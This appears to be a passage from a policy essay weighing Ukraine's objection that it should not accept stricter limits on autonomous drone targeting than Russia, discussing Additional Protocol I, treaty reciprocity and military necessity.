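A common Ukrainian objection to strict limits is that a state under attack should not have to follow stricter rules than its enemy does. Russia started the war, jams Ukrainian drones and, by Ukrainian accounts, already uses drones that no operator can reach. If Ukrainian drones have to break off when their links fail, Ukrainian soldiers suffer the consequences. Ukraine used this reasoning in June 2025, when it moved to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines and which Russia never joined. The argument would also support Kokhanovskyy's campaign to relax Ukraine's rules against fully autonomous targeting.

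Ukraine's duty to spare civilians does not depend on how Russia behaves. Additional Protocol I, which binds both countries, forbids attacks on civilians even as reprisals. If Russian conduct set the standard, Russia's attacks on cars and buses in Kherson would weaken Ukraine's obligations to people who had nothing to do with those attacks. Many of the bystanders near Ukraine's targets are Ukrainian citizens in occupied territory.

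This is a good answer for proposals that apply existing law, but several go further. The protocol does not require five seconds of thought or ban neural networks. If only Ukraine adopted such rules, they would put it at a military disadvantage, so the objection to them is serious.

Article 7 of the Geneva convention deals with part of this unfairness. A state that joins one of the convention's protocols is bound by it only toward other states that have joined and toward outside states that accept and apply it. If Russia refused to join a protocol on autonomous weapons, the protocol would not bind Ukraine in its war with Russia. Ukraine could therefore sign without giving Russia an advantage, but people living near the front would gain nothing from its signature.

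The weight of the objection from military necessity also depends on how much military capability a limit would take away. Most of the proposals leave target lock largely intact, at least against vehicles, so the need for target lock is a weak reason to reject them. A ban on searching for targets after link loss would take away more, since a jammed drone that might have found a target would come down instead. On a busy road, though, the military benefit of searching is also doubtful, because the drone may well hit a civilian vehicle. The argument from necessity is strongest for searches where there are no civilians, and Carey's map would allow those anyway.
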